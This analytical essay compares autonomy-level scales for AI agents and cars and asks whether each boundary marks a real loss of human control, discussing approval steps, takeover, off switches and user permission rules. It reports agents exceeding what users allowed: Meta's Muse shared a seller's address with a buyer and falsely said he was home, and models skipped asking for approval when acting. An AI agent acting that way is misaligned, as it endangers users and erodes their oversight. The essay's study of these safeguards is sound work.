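A much broader objection came in 2012 from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, its task force reviewed many studies of autonomy levels and called the levels "counter-productive" because they focus on the computer and neglect how the computer and its operator work together. The task force also objected that levels wrongly imply that autonomy comes in discrete steps and that a vehicle can operate at one level for an entire mission. It recommended abandoning efforts to define levels.

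The same task force thought that the military was underusing autonomous systems, so this view didn't come from wanting less automation. It proposed instead a framework for deciding which cognitive functions the human and the computer should each perform, with the answer varying by mission phase and by a person's place in the chain of command. That is a strong argument against giving a whole system one number, but a much weaker one against drawing a line for a single function, since using the board's own framework also requires assigning each function to the human or the computer.

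Companies that tried levels ran into the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning quote an FAA working group on airlines that had trained pilots with a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that didn't form a hierarchy, so several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop for petroleum engineers, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody did.

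Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies people must lose control as machines do more. He proposes two dimensions, the amount of automation and the amount of human control. A surgical robot can be high on both, because its automation lets the surgeon make more precise incisions. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since nobody has time to intervene, and a bicycle is the reverse. He includes the SAE levels among the scales that unnecessarily trade automation off against control.

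Shneiderman's examples show that the amount of automation doesn't determine the amount of human control, but they don't show that control over a particular decision comes in degrees. A surgeon directs where the robot cuts, while the driver of a crashing car can't veto the airbag. His argument therefore mainly applies to scales that measure how much the machine does, and a scale based on what the user can still do could still be valid.

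Levels are usually defended as a common language. SAE says its levels are meant to "facilitate clear communications" and that the standard "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". The levels have served that purpose well. The US Department of Transportation adopted them in its policy on automated vehicles, and as of 2023 Warg and colleagues knew of no rival that was comparably accepted.

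But a common vocabulary can have consequences that its creators disclaimed. When Canellas and Haga wrote, many US states allowed cars up to level 2 without formal regulation, so the level a manufacturer assigned to a car could determine whether it needed the state's permission.

Others defend levels as a design tool. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its usefulness. Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human–Computer Configurations*, used the four functions and the ten levels to design software that extracts information from written ideas. They found that this framework was the only one they reviewed that gave designers clear guidance. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative doesn't make a framework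 with poor predictions useful. Both sides may be right about different tasks, since a list of options can help someone design software without predicting how a crew will respond to an emergency.

### From cars to software agents

Agents have almost the same problem as level 2 driving automation. A developer can make the user responsible for checking each action, just as SAE makes the driver responsible for watching the road, but the level doesn't show that anyone checks.

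The Defense Science Board's objection to assigning one level to an entire mission also applies to AI agents. An agent might search the web unsupervised, draft an email, and wait for approval before sending it. A separate level for each function would describe that agent better than a single level.

The experimental findings transfer less well, because they measure how people cope when they suddenly have to do the work themselves. A driver may have only seconds to respond. A coding agent's user can often stop it, read what it changed and undo the changes the next day. Checking in advance matters more for actions that nobody can undo, such as some payments. Reversibility may therefore matter more for agents than the boundary between informing and deciding, though the automation experiments didn't test this.

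A person who takes over must also be able to do the job. Drivers have licences, but people often give agents work that they couldn't do themselves, such as writing a program in a language they don't know. These users can only stop the agent, which isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. An equivalent of SAE level 4 would be an agent that can always bring its work to a safe state by itself. None of the four scales for AI agents makes this its main criterion.

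The SAE definition of level 4 also relies on a specified domain, where the carmaker can test the system. The domain of an agent with a web browser includes any site it can reach, and a new tool can quickly extend that domain. If the domain has no comparable limit, claiming that the agent needs no supervision is closer to claiming SAE level 5 than level 4.

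## Google DeepMind's levels: boundaries drawn by the AI's role

The car and undersea scales divide a task between a person and a machine, whereas Morris and colleagues sort uses of AI by the role it plays for a person. They mainly study progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, so they pair each autonomy level with a forecast of how capable AI must be before people can use it in that role.

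### Six roles and the capability each one needs

Morris and colleagues grade capability by performance and generality. The performance grades compare a system with people: Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A narrow system is graded on a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system has to reach the grade on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, therefore counts as Superhuman Narrow AI. The chatbots of September 2023 counted as Emerging AGI, although they were already Competent at short essays.

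A capability level "unlocks" a role if people could possibly, or would likely, deploy and adopt AI successfully in that role.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Unlocked by | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper, typing in a text editor | No AI needed | Those that exist already |
| 1, Tool | The human fully controls the task and uses AI for mundane subtasks | Search engine, grammar checker, translation app for signs | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | De-skilling, disruption of established industries |
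| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantive role, but only when a human invokes it | Summarising documents, generating code, recommending most of a person's entertainment | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Human and AI are co-equal and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess-playing AI, socialising with AI-generated personalities | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Anthropomorphisation, such as one-sided ("parasocial") attachment; rapid societal change |
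| 4, Expert | The AI drives the interaction; the human guides, gives feedback or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass job loss, societal-scale ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, Agent | "Fully autonomous AI" | Autonomous personal assistants, "not yet unlocked" | Likely: Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

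General systems can take on some roles at a lower grade than narrow ones because their abilities are uneven. A chatbot rated Emerging overall may be Expert at a few tasks, and it can act as a consultant on those.

### From no AI to collaborator

A user who moves from no AI to AI as a tool loses no control channel, because they still control the whole task. Where the line falls depends on what counts as AI. Morris and colleagues class calculators and compilers as non-AI, but they class simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) as Emerging Narrow AI. Reversing either classification would not change anyone's risk.

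A line there is still useful. Morris and colleagues defend the "No AI" level for education, enjoyment, assessment and safety. They argue that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners and driving examiners may want a car that can't. A school that bans AI from an exam also needs a line, though it could reasonably allow spelling checkers and forbid grammar checkers, or allow both.

The next boundary separates "mundane" subtasks from a "substantive" role. A code generator might complete a word, a line, a function or a whole program, and there is no clear point at which its contribution becomes substantive. The condition that a human must invoke the AI doesn't separate them either, because a translation app also runs only when a user invokes it.

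Moving from tool to consultant does change how easily the user can check the result. A writer can compare a suggested comma with her own sentence, but someone who reads a summary can't tell what it omits without reading the documents. More errors therefore get through as the AI contributes more, but the increase is gradual and depends on the reader. The boundary is also unstable, because a developer can turn a search engine from a tool into a consultant overnight by adding summaries, even though its users keep typing the same queries.

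The boundary between consultant and collaborator is the least clear of the five. Morris and colleagues don't specify what the human and AI are equal in, or who prevails if they disagree. In both of their examples, the human can close the program at any time, so no control channel disappears. Their chess example also fits the consultant level, because a player who asks a chess program to analyse her games when she wants help is invoking it. The best chess programs, which Morris and colleagues class as Superhuman, are also not her equals at chess.

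Whether an AI works "only when invoked" would make a better boundary than whether it is the user's equal. An AI that starts work nobody requested can take an action that its user doesn't know to look for and so can't refuse. Morris and colleagues use the "only when invoked" condition to define Level 2 but don't say whether it still applies at Level 3.

In 2026 the condition became important to real products. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, the investor M.G. Siegler sees the ability to work proactively as the big difference between the new assistants and earlier ones. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, have narrower permissions when they work unasked. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a Dot whose user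 hasn't assigned it anything carries out "proactive research" through read-only connections, so it can't send messages or take other actions without permission. An outsider could check this boundary by inspecting the permissions, without judging whether the AI is a consultant or a collaborator.

Other scales don't consistently separate the consultant from the collaborator. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) has only three levels: tool, partner and autonomous agent. Its partner helps shape the work under human guidance, which seems to cover both roles. Feng and colleagues use both names but in the opposite order, with the collaborator at L2 and the consultant at L3. This is because they name the user's role, so their consultant is the person the agent consults.

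### Who drives

Between collaborator and expert, the AI takes over the direction of the work. By Level 4, a person may do subtasks for the AI, whereas at Level 1 the AI does them for a person. People could lose substantial control at this point, because someone who no longer chooses the next step can object only to the steps they notice. The three-level scheme keeps a line in roughly the same place, since its top level begins where people mainly supply goals, constraints or success criteria and the AI does the planning. This is only modest evidence that the boundary is principled, because any three-level scale has to put two boundaries somewhere.

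Morris and colleagues seem to have chosen protein folding as an example for Level 4 because of how capable the AI is, although the levels are supposed to describe its role. A scientist who uses AlphaFold gives it an amino acid sequence and gets back a predicted structure. The program is far better than the scientist at this task, but the scientist chooses the protein and decides what to do with the prediction.

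Control can also pass between the user and the agent several times within one task. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes a product that lets the user take over and later hand control back. The agent can also return control to the user or ask for feedback, and in some cases it proceeds if no feedback arrives. The index assigns these behaviours to three levels of Feng and colleagues' scale.

That last behaviour suggests a firmer criterion, which is whether the work stops or continues if the user doesn't respond. SAE levels 3 and 4 differ in a similar way, by what happens when a driver doesn't respond. A developer knows whether the agent will stop, and a tester can find out by ignoring its question.

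Lassiter and Bent cite Shome and colleagues (2026), who found that people using agents were uncertain about their role in the interaction and that some misunderstood when they needed to take over. A scale that defines autonomy by the style of interaction has a problem if users are mistaken about that style.

### A fully autonomous AI that consults people

The step from Level 4 to Level 5 seems to remove the most human control. People guide a Level 4 system and give it feedback, but the table's entry for Level 5 mentions no human. In the text, however, Morris and colleagues write that their definition implies an AI that can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight but "knows when to consult humans".

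A person therefore still has a role at Level 5, but only when the AI asks for one. This resembles the ninth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer informs the human only if it decides to. This protects the user only against problems the agent recognises, and the errors a user most needs to catch are the ones it misses. So the boundary is a strong candidate for a principled one on the control test, although "fully autonomous" overstates the agent's independence at Level 5.

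Including good judgement in the definition of Level 5 would also leave the scale with no place for an unsupervised agent with poor judgement, which is the kind a regulator would most want to identify. Suppose two agents have identical permissions and no supervision, but only the first checks with its user before giving a stranger the user's address. If Level 5 requires knowing when to consult, only the first agent qualifies. The second doesn't fit Level 4 either, because nobody is guiding it.

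Morris and colleagues may have meant the sentence as a condition for success. They write elsewhere that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if a system has certain metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a human for help. This reading also explains why they list misalignment among the risks of Level 5, which would be odd if every Level 5 system were aligned by definition. On this reading, both agents would be at Level 5, but one would be unfit for it.

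This interpretation makes the boundary easier to observe, since an assessor would only need to know what the agent may do without a person. But it also includes systems that need very little capability. A spam filter that deletes messages before anyone sees them is fully autonomous at its one task without being Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Morris and colleagues list no narrow system that could unlock Level 5, so they were evidently thinking of an assistant that does a wide range of work.

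The alternative is to test an agent's judgement directly. Morris and colleagues want a future AGI benchmark to include knowing when to ask for help, but they don't propose one. Companies already sell agents that depend on this ability. Claude Duet, which Anthropic (2026) opened as a research preview on October 21, monitors a user's email, calendar and other apps. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet raises only what it decides needs a person's attention, and that Anthropic acknowledges the agent can misjudge urgency or misread context.

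Duet's design also requires permission before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything, whether or not the agent recognises the action as risky. In this respect Duet is closer to Level 4, but it resembles Level 5 in choosing what to bring to its user's attention.

### Whether the risks belong to the levels

Morris and colleagues head their risk column "Example Risks Introduced". If a level introduces a risk, other products at that level should carry it too, but the examples at Levels 2 and 3 differ in their risks. At Level 3, someone may well become attached to an AI personality, but a chess program that reports the best move gives them little reason to. At Level 2, a recommender system might radicalise its users, while a code generator probably won't.

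The assistants of 2026 show that attachment isn't specific to collaborators either. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book holidays, greets users as a fuzzy character named Jolly. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes Dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. Anthropic invites people to message Duet as they would message a person. These agents do far more by themselves than a chess program, but any attachment would come mostly from how they look and talk, and Meta could change Muse's appearance without changing its permissions.

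Over-trust can arise at any level where someone relies on a machine, because it depends on the gap between how reliable the user thinks the system is and how reliable it is. Morris and colleagues list "over-reliance" at Level 1 and "over-trust" at Level 2, though it is hard to see how a person could reduce one without reducing the other.

Job loss depends more on capability, cost and demand than on autonomy. If ten programmers with a Level 2 code generator can do the work of fifteen, and their employer has no extra work to give them, five may lose their jobs even though people still direct all the coding. Morris and colleagues link job displacement to Expert AGI, a capability level. They also list it as a risk of autonomy Level 4, which Expert AGI unlocks, so their account doesn't show whether autonomy adds to the effect of capability.

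Concentration of power depends on market share as well. The Week's *Muse* reports that Meta plans to take a small fee on purchases made through the agent, and Noah Shinn, who founded the rival startup Instinct, expects most online spending to eventually pass through personal agents. A company whose agent handled a large share of that spending would be powerful even if its users had to approve each purchase.

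Misalignment more plausibly depends on the level. It can occur before Level 5, since a recommender that maximises viewing time against its users' interests is plainly misaligned at Level 2. But removing supervision raises u, the share of uncaught errors in the earlier formula, by an amount that depends on how good the supervision was.

The permissions given to Muse illustrate this effect. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, used it to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and falsely confirmed that he was at home. The buyer arrived at night. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. A later Associated Press account, relayed in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, attributed the incident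 to the "always allow" permission Robb had granted. He had expected Muse to ask before accepting offers or sharing personal details.

If Robb had required approval for each message, he would have had a chance to withhold his address. Muse's mascot, number of users and owner would have been the same. Of the risks in the column, only the failure to catch the agent's mistakes clearly changes with the approval setting.

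Morris and colleagues write that risk depends substantially on the interface, task, scenario and user as well as on autonomy, and they offer the column as examples. Designers can use it as a reminder of what to consider, but a rule that addressed attachment only at Level 3 or job loss only at Level 4 would miss most of the products that cause them.

### The forecast about personal assistants

Morris and colleagues marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked" in 2023. A later revision of their paper, which cites work from 2025, kept the label. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes as able to click through websites and gather information from them. By July 2026 its successor, ChatGPT Work, could do much longer jobs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced it as an agent that can stay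 with a project for hours and complete its steps independently. Muse and Dots followed in September, and Duet in October.

Muse had more than 10 million downloads in a little over a month and was keeping users at about the same rate as ChatGPT. Instinct told the Hindustan Times' source that around half the people who sign up still use its assistant at least weekly after the first month, and that about 40% connect a credit card within three weeks. Both of Instinct's figures are self-reported, and the 40% figure doesn't show how many users let the agent spend without asking.

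Whether companies deployed them *successfully* is less certain. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted actions by Muse, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee, who had never discussed banking with Muse, received two bank balances in a chat about fishing weather. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she hadn't knowingly connected. Meta described the examples as "isolated incidents" and attributed many of the apparent account mix-ups to hallucinations, which are details a model makes up. With millions of downloads, these posts can't establish a failure rate, but they show that the agent sometimes contacts people for no good reason.

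One could still defend the forecast on the grounds that these assistants aren't fully autonomous. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* notes that users can step in at any time, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Assistent im Hintergrund* (2026) reports that a Dot's profile shows what it is working on. Level 5 would then remain empty, but almost every difference between these products would fall within Level 4 or below, including the difference between an agent that asks before each sale and Robb's agent, which didn't ask.

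Another defence is that the models behind the assistants may have reached Exceptional AGI. Nobody can settle this by the paper's standard, because Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and leave open how many tasks a system must pass. But their criteria include knowing when to ask for help, and Muse's behaviour in Robb's case is evidence that it falls short on that criterion, since a sensible human assistant with the same permission would probably have checked before inviting a stranger to the house.

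A more likely explanation is that companies released assistants before the models had the judgement Morris and colleagues expected them to need, and made up for some of the shortfall with restrictions. Duet can't trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if its user approves, and it pays with a virtual card. Dots' users can choose which actions need approval, which are blocked and which the agent may take alone. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a similar choice for Claude, whose user might always allow it to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Users can now set the boundary between Levels 4 and 5 for each action.

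This counts against the forecast in the unlocking column, which is based on how capable the model is and leaves out what it is allowed to do. It also supports Morris and colleagues' argument that capability unlocks styles of interaction but doesn't determine which one is used. They foresaw that developers might build an AGI and not deploy it autonomously, or might give it different levels of autonomy in different circumstances. The permission settings of 2026 already vary autonomy in this second way. Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design choice, even for a very capable model.

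*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades an agent's capability from C1 to C5 and sets a maximum autonomy level for each grade, from A1 for the least capable agents to A5 for the most capable. Capability "informs—but does not determine" the level that an organisation then permits, so a C5 agent may still have to work at A2. An organisation that released a weak agent with too much autonomy would be breaking a rule under this scheme, whereas under Morris and colleagues' scheme it would only have acted earlier than they predicted.

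## User-role levels: boundaries drawn by what the user can still do

Morris and colleagues look at what the AI does for a person, while Feng and colleagues look at what is left for the person to do. Without changing the model, tools or environment, a developer can choose when the agent stops, what it asks, and whether its user can step in.

### One agent at five levels

To show this, Feng and colleagues take their research agent through all five levels. The agent shares an ordinary computer with its user, and its model can operate graphical programs about as well as the computer-using model OpenAI released in early 2025. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

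At L1, the user does the research and the agent assists. It suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions when the user starts plotting data. It takes no further action unless the user starts or approves that action.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. They work in parallel and collect their findings in a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports this and the user decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over and finish that part.

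At L3, the agent does most of the work. It drafts a plan, and the user asks for changes instead of making them. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent removes the analysis step. Later, the agent asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps.

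At L4, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan without asking for feedback, chooses the datasets itself, and contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing, it proposes a casual report in bullet points and waits for the user to confirm.

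At L5, the user submits the request and receives a finished report with code and charts. While the agent works, the user can only read the activity logs or press an emergency off switch.

| What the user can do | L1 Operator | L2 Collaborator | L3 Consultant | L4 Approver | L5 Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or approve every action | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shape the plan | Makes it | Edits it | Asks for changes | Sees it | Can follow it in the logs |
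| Edit the agent's work, take over | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not; can pause and ask for changes | No means described | No |
| State preferences when the agent asks | Makes these choices alone | Yes | Yes | Mostly yes-or-no answers | No |
| Approve consequential actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through logs |
| Shut the agent down | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

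Feng and colleagues require an off switch only at L5, but presumably the user of any other agent could also close the program.

### L1 to L2: the agent starts its own work

An L1 user knows that nothing happens without their say-so. At L2 the agent can work while the user is busy, so the user may learn of an error only after it has happened. The boundary between L1 and L2 seems to pass the control test, because the user can no longer veto every action.

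The requirement for L1 is "invocation or approval before actions", but those are different safeguards. Every agent on the scale needs an invocation, even at L5, because the user is defined as whoever makes the initial request. L1 must therefore differ in how much one request can set off. A user might ask for a summary of a page, a chart of a dataset, a chapter or a whole report, and no obvious point in that series separates assistance from independent work. Feng and colleagues list the boundary between short-term and long-term planning among their open questions. Morris and colleagues' phrase "only when invoked" has the same weakness.

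Requiring approval before each action draws a sharper boundary that a tester can check, but it doesn't always coincide with the boundary based on planning. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It still works out how to do the task, so it resembles L1 in its approvals and L3 or L4 in its planning.

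How sharply expected harm rises depends on the tools. The research agent's unapproved actions at L2 are mostly reading and note-taking, where a mistake wastes time. The same step would raise expected harm more for an agent with access to a company's email. Reavis also separates approval of each action from approval of a whole plan, which gives some support for a boundary here if it is based on approval and not on planning.

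### L2 to L3: takeover and free editing

At L2 the user can correct the agent's work directly. At L3 they usually have to ask the agent to correct it, which is a problem if the agent misunderstands the request or can't carry it out.

Being unable to edit the agent's draft matters little for the research report, because the user can copy the draft into another document and delete the invented references there. It matters more when the work exists in only one place, as with the half-finished move of customer records from one database to another. The user can pause the agent, but the records stay split between the two databases.

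Takeover also affects who handles passwords. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a browser agent that asks its user to take over whenever a page needs login or payment details, and doesn't record what the user types. In the L3 example, the agent asks the user for sign-in credentials. Feng and colleagues warn that L4 agents raise security concerns because they store such information. A developer could avoid this with a separate login window, so the risk doesn't come from the level itself.

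Feng and colleagues write only that at L3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking control. A tester can easily check whether an agent has a takeover button, but if some L3 agents have one, its absence can't define the level. The remaining criterion is then that the agent takes more of the initiative, which is a matter of degree.

The other three scales don't draw a line at takeover either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, matches L2 to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, where the agent relies on its principal only for critical determinations. That description fits L4 at least as well, since an L4 agent works alone until it needs approval for something important. Feng co-created the scale that includes L2 and L4, yet the Index's match is two levels away from another plausible one, so rules for translating between the scales will be unreliable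 for these levels.

### L3 to L4: fewer questions

Feng and colleagues use the format of the report to explain the boundary between L3 and L4. An L3 agent might ask the user what matters most in the report, while an L4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. But if the user says no, the L4 agent offers alternatives, which also asks for a preference. A developer could build a series of agents that ask open questions, offer five formats, offer two, or propose one, and any line through that series would be conventional.

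A firmer difference is that the L3 agent waits for the user's reaction to its plan before it begins, and the L4 agent doesn't. If the user doesn't want data analysis, the L3 agent drops that step before spending any time on it. The L4 user can see the same step coming, but it is unclear whether they can stop it. According to the essay, the user "is only required to interact" when the agent meets a blocker, which leaves open whether they may interrupt at other times.

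An observer can easily tell whether an agent waits for the user to accept its plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent generally can't edit the user's source files until the user approves a plan, which they can open in a text editor and change. The approval prompt also lets the user choose between reviewing each edit and letting the agent continue with few interruptions. So a user can edit a plan as an L2 collaborator would, then press one key and have the agent work much more like an L4 agent.

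Harm probably increases only slightly at this boundary, because agents on both sides ask before taking consequential actions. The L4 user is more likely to get the wrong report than an unwanted payment. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend L4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. An early mistake can still be serious if hundreds of later steps build on it.

*Separating Capability from Permission* has a related boundary above its A3, where control shifts from supervising an agent while it runs to setting the rules beforehand. Feng and colleagues' L4 user does something similar by specifying the conditions for approval at the start. However, an A3 agent must also be interruptible and its actions reversible, which Feng and colleagues treat separately or don't mention.

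### L4 to L5: the last chance to refuse

An L4 user can refuse one payment and let the rest of the task continue. An L5 user who sees a problem in the logs can only let the agent continue or shut it down completely. If the research agent picks a flawed dataset, for example, its user must accept the dataset or give up the report.

At L5, the user can no longer approve or reject the agent's actions. This is the clearest loss of control on the scale, and a developer can tell from the design whether it has happened. How much harm follows depends on how good the approver was and what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed test environments.

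Some agents in use may give their users even less control than L5 does. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, run autonomously with no documented stop option. The researchers relied on public information and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so these four may have an undocumented one. If they don't, they fall outside the scale, since L5 requires a stop option. This requirement is also easily lost when others adopt the levels. Liu and colleagues, for example, summarise L5 as an agent whose user can only monitor it.

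Mirsky's scale, which *Agents of Chaos* uses, ranks an agent higher if it can hand over to a person when it can't handle a situation. Feng and colleagues' scale instead ranks an agent lower if it comes back to its user, because its levels record how little the agent involves the user.

### Whether control has to disappear in this order

The scale is most simply read as a list of control channels that the user loses one by one. Leaving L1 aside, and assuming that the user can always see the logs and stop the agent, three channels remain: taking over, stating preferences when asked, and approving consequential actions. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and the levels cover four of them.

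| Take over | State preferences | Approve | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | L2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | L3 |
| No | No | Yes | L4 |
| No | No | No | L5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | No | None |

The order in which users lose abilities as agents become more autonomous is partly unavoidable. Anyone who can take over a task can also stop it, and an off switch is of little use to someone who can't see what the agent is doing, so it makes sense that users keep the logs and the off switch longest. But there is no similar reason why users must lose takeover before consultation, or consultation before approval.

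Suppose the research agent never asks its user anything. It makes its own plan, skips paywalled articles and chooses the report's format, but its user can watch the screen and at any moment take the mouse, correct the document and hand control back. This looks like an L2 agent because it has the two controls that L2 requires, takeover and a shared view of progress. Like an L5 agent, it needs no involvement from its user, but the only means of involvement an L5 agent provides is the off switch.

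The contradiction arises because Feng and colleagues combine how much user involvement the agent needs or requests with how much involvement the user can choose to have. Their definition of autonomy concerns the first. Their proposed test measures the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed, so it would rate this agent L5 if it did the research well alone, with or without a takeover button.

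Existing products come close to the missing combinations. ChatGPT agent lets the user take over at any point and also asks permission before consequential actions, according to OpenAI. Operator also combines takeover with confirmations, and Feng and colleagues class it as L2. Claude Code's auto mode "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", but the user can switch a running session back to Manual mode at any time. A user can therefore regain a control channel mid-task, which a scale of successive losses of control doesn't show.

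Staufer and colleagues deal with this by assigning ranges, such as L2 to L4 for ChatGPT agent and L4 to L5 for Perplexity's Comet browser. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 while a business sets them up and at L5 once an event, such as a change in a database, triggers them. These ranges are probably more accurate than single numbers, but whether a rule that applies from L4 upward covers an agent rated L2 to L4 depends on which mode the agent is in.

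It isn't obvious which missing combination is riskier, either. Approval catches an error if the agent requests approval for that action and the user spots the problem. Takeover catches it if the user is watching and spots the problem in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of an agent's errors occur in actions that need approval, and that users spot 80% of the errors in the actions they review or watch. Approval then catches 48% of all errors. With an agent that never asks, takeover catches 16% if the user watches 20% of the time and 72% if they watch 90% of the time. The ranking depends on how attentive the user is, which the design doesn't determine.

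### Which actions are consequential

Above L2, the levels depend heavily on which actions count as "consequential". If every action counts, an L4 agent must ask before each one, as an L1 agent may have to, but if none does, it asks only when it gets stuck. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential, and leave the problem open.

Developers differ on which actions should need the user's approval. OpenAI gave submitting an order and sending an email as examples for Operator. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers actions that may be hard to undo or that create "a financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment". *Magentic-UI* (2025), which presents a research system for agents that work with people, has a broader test. It instructs a model to require approval for anything irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful,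 including code that creates files the user didn't approve. The research agent might need approval under this test, but not under OpenAI's, to save a chart as a new file.

People disagree about individual cases too. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students labeled 156 short scenarios in which an agent was about to take an action, such as deleting a file or changing a calendar. For each one, they chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three students can't represent users in general, but if they disagree this often about short, tidy descriptions, an assessor will struggle to judge whether an agent asks whenever it should.

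Whether an agent should go ahead depends on the user's request as well as the action. In some scenarios, the agent was about to make the same calendar edit, but the user had asked it either to move the meeting or only to look for conflicts. When nobody had requested the action, the share of the students' votes for going ahead fell from 81% to 53%. The drop was much larger for the ten models that Pochampally tested, at 78 to 100 percentage points. A fixed list of consequential actions can't capture this difference, because the edit is identical in both cases.

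The models' stated judgments also predicted their behaviour poorly. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with simulated tools than when it only judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who relies on the model to notice consequential actions may therefore intend to build an L4 agent but end up with something close to L5.

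Feng and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the user can draw the line. An L4 agent must have customisable conditions for approval, and in their example the user sets these before the work starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested such rules. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. One rule can cover many tools, so the user doesn't need to know which program sends the money.

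Explicit rules also seem easier for models to follow. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy, they made the right decision in at least 97% of cases, averaged across the types of decision. A developer can also take the decision away from the model. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for a tool still prompts the user in auto mode, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool in every mode. The resulting boundary is conventional, because another user could reasonably choose differently, but an outsider can check it.

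No list is complete, however. In the study of user-written policies, five actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. A user who sets no conditions also relies on the model's judgment again.

The agent's tools also affect the boundary. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels for regulated industries, treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by the tool and the practical cost of undoing the action. Who approves the action is a separate matter of autonomy. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' distinction between autonomy and agency, but it means that an L4 agent's approval step has no effect unless the agent has consequential tools. If the calculator agent had an approval step, it would probably never use it, and an observer could hardly tell whether it was at L4 or L5. The difference would be obvious if the agent had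 access to a bank account.

### When the user is another AI

An agent's user can be another program, so a level describes only the agent's relationship with its caller. For example, a chatbot might consult a medical agent on a person's behalf. If the medical agent is at L4, it asks its user for approval before it books an appointment. Its user is the chatbot, so the chatbot approves. If the chatbot runs at L5, the person learns of the booking only from a log. The medical agent is still correctly rated L4, although no human approved the booking.

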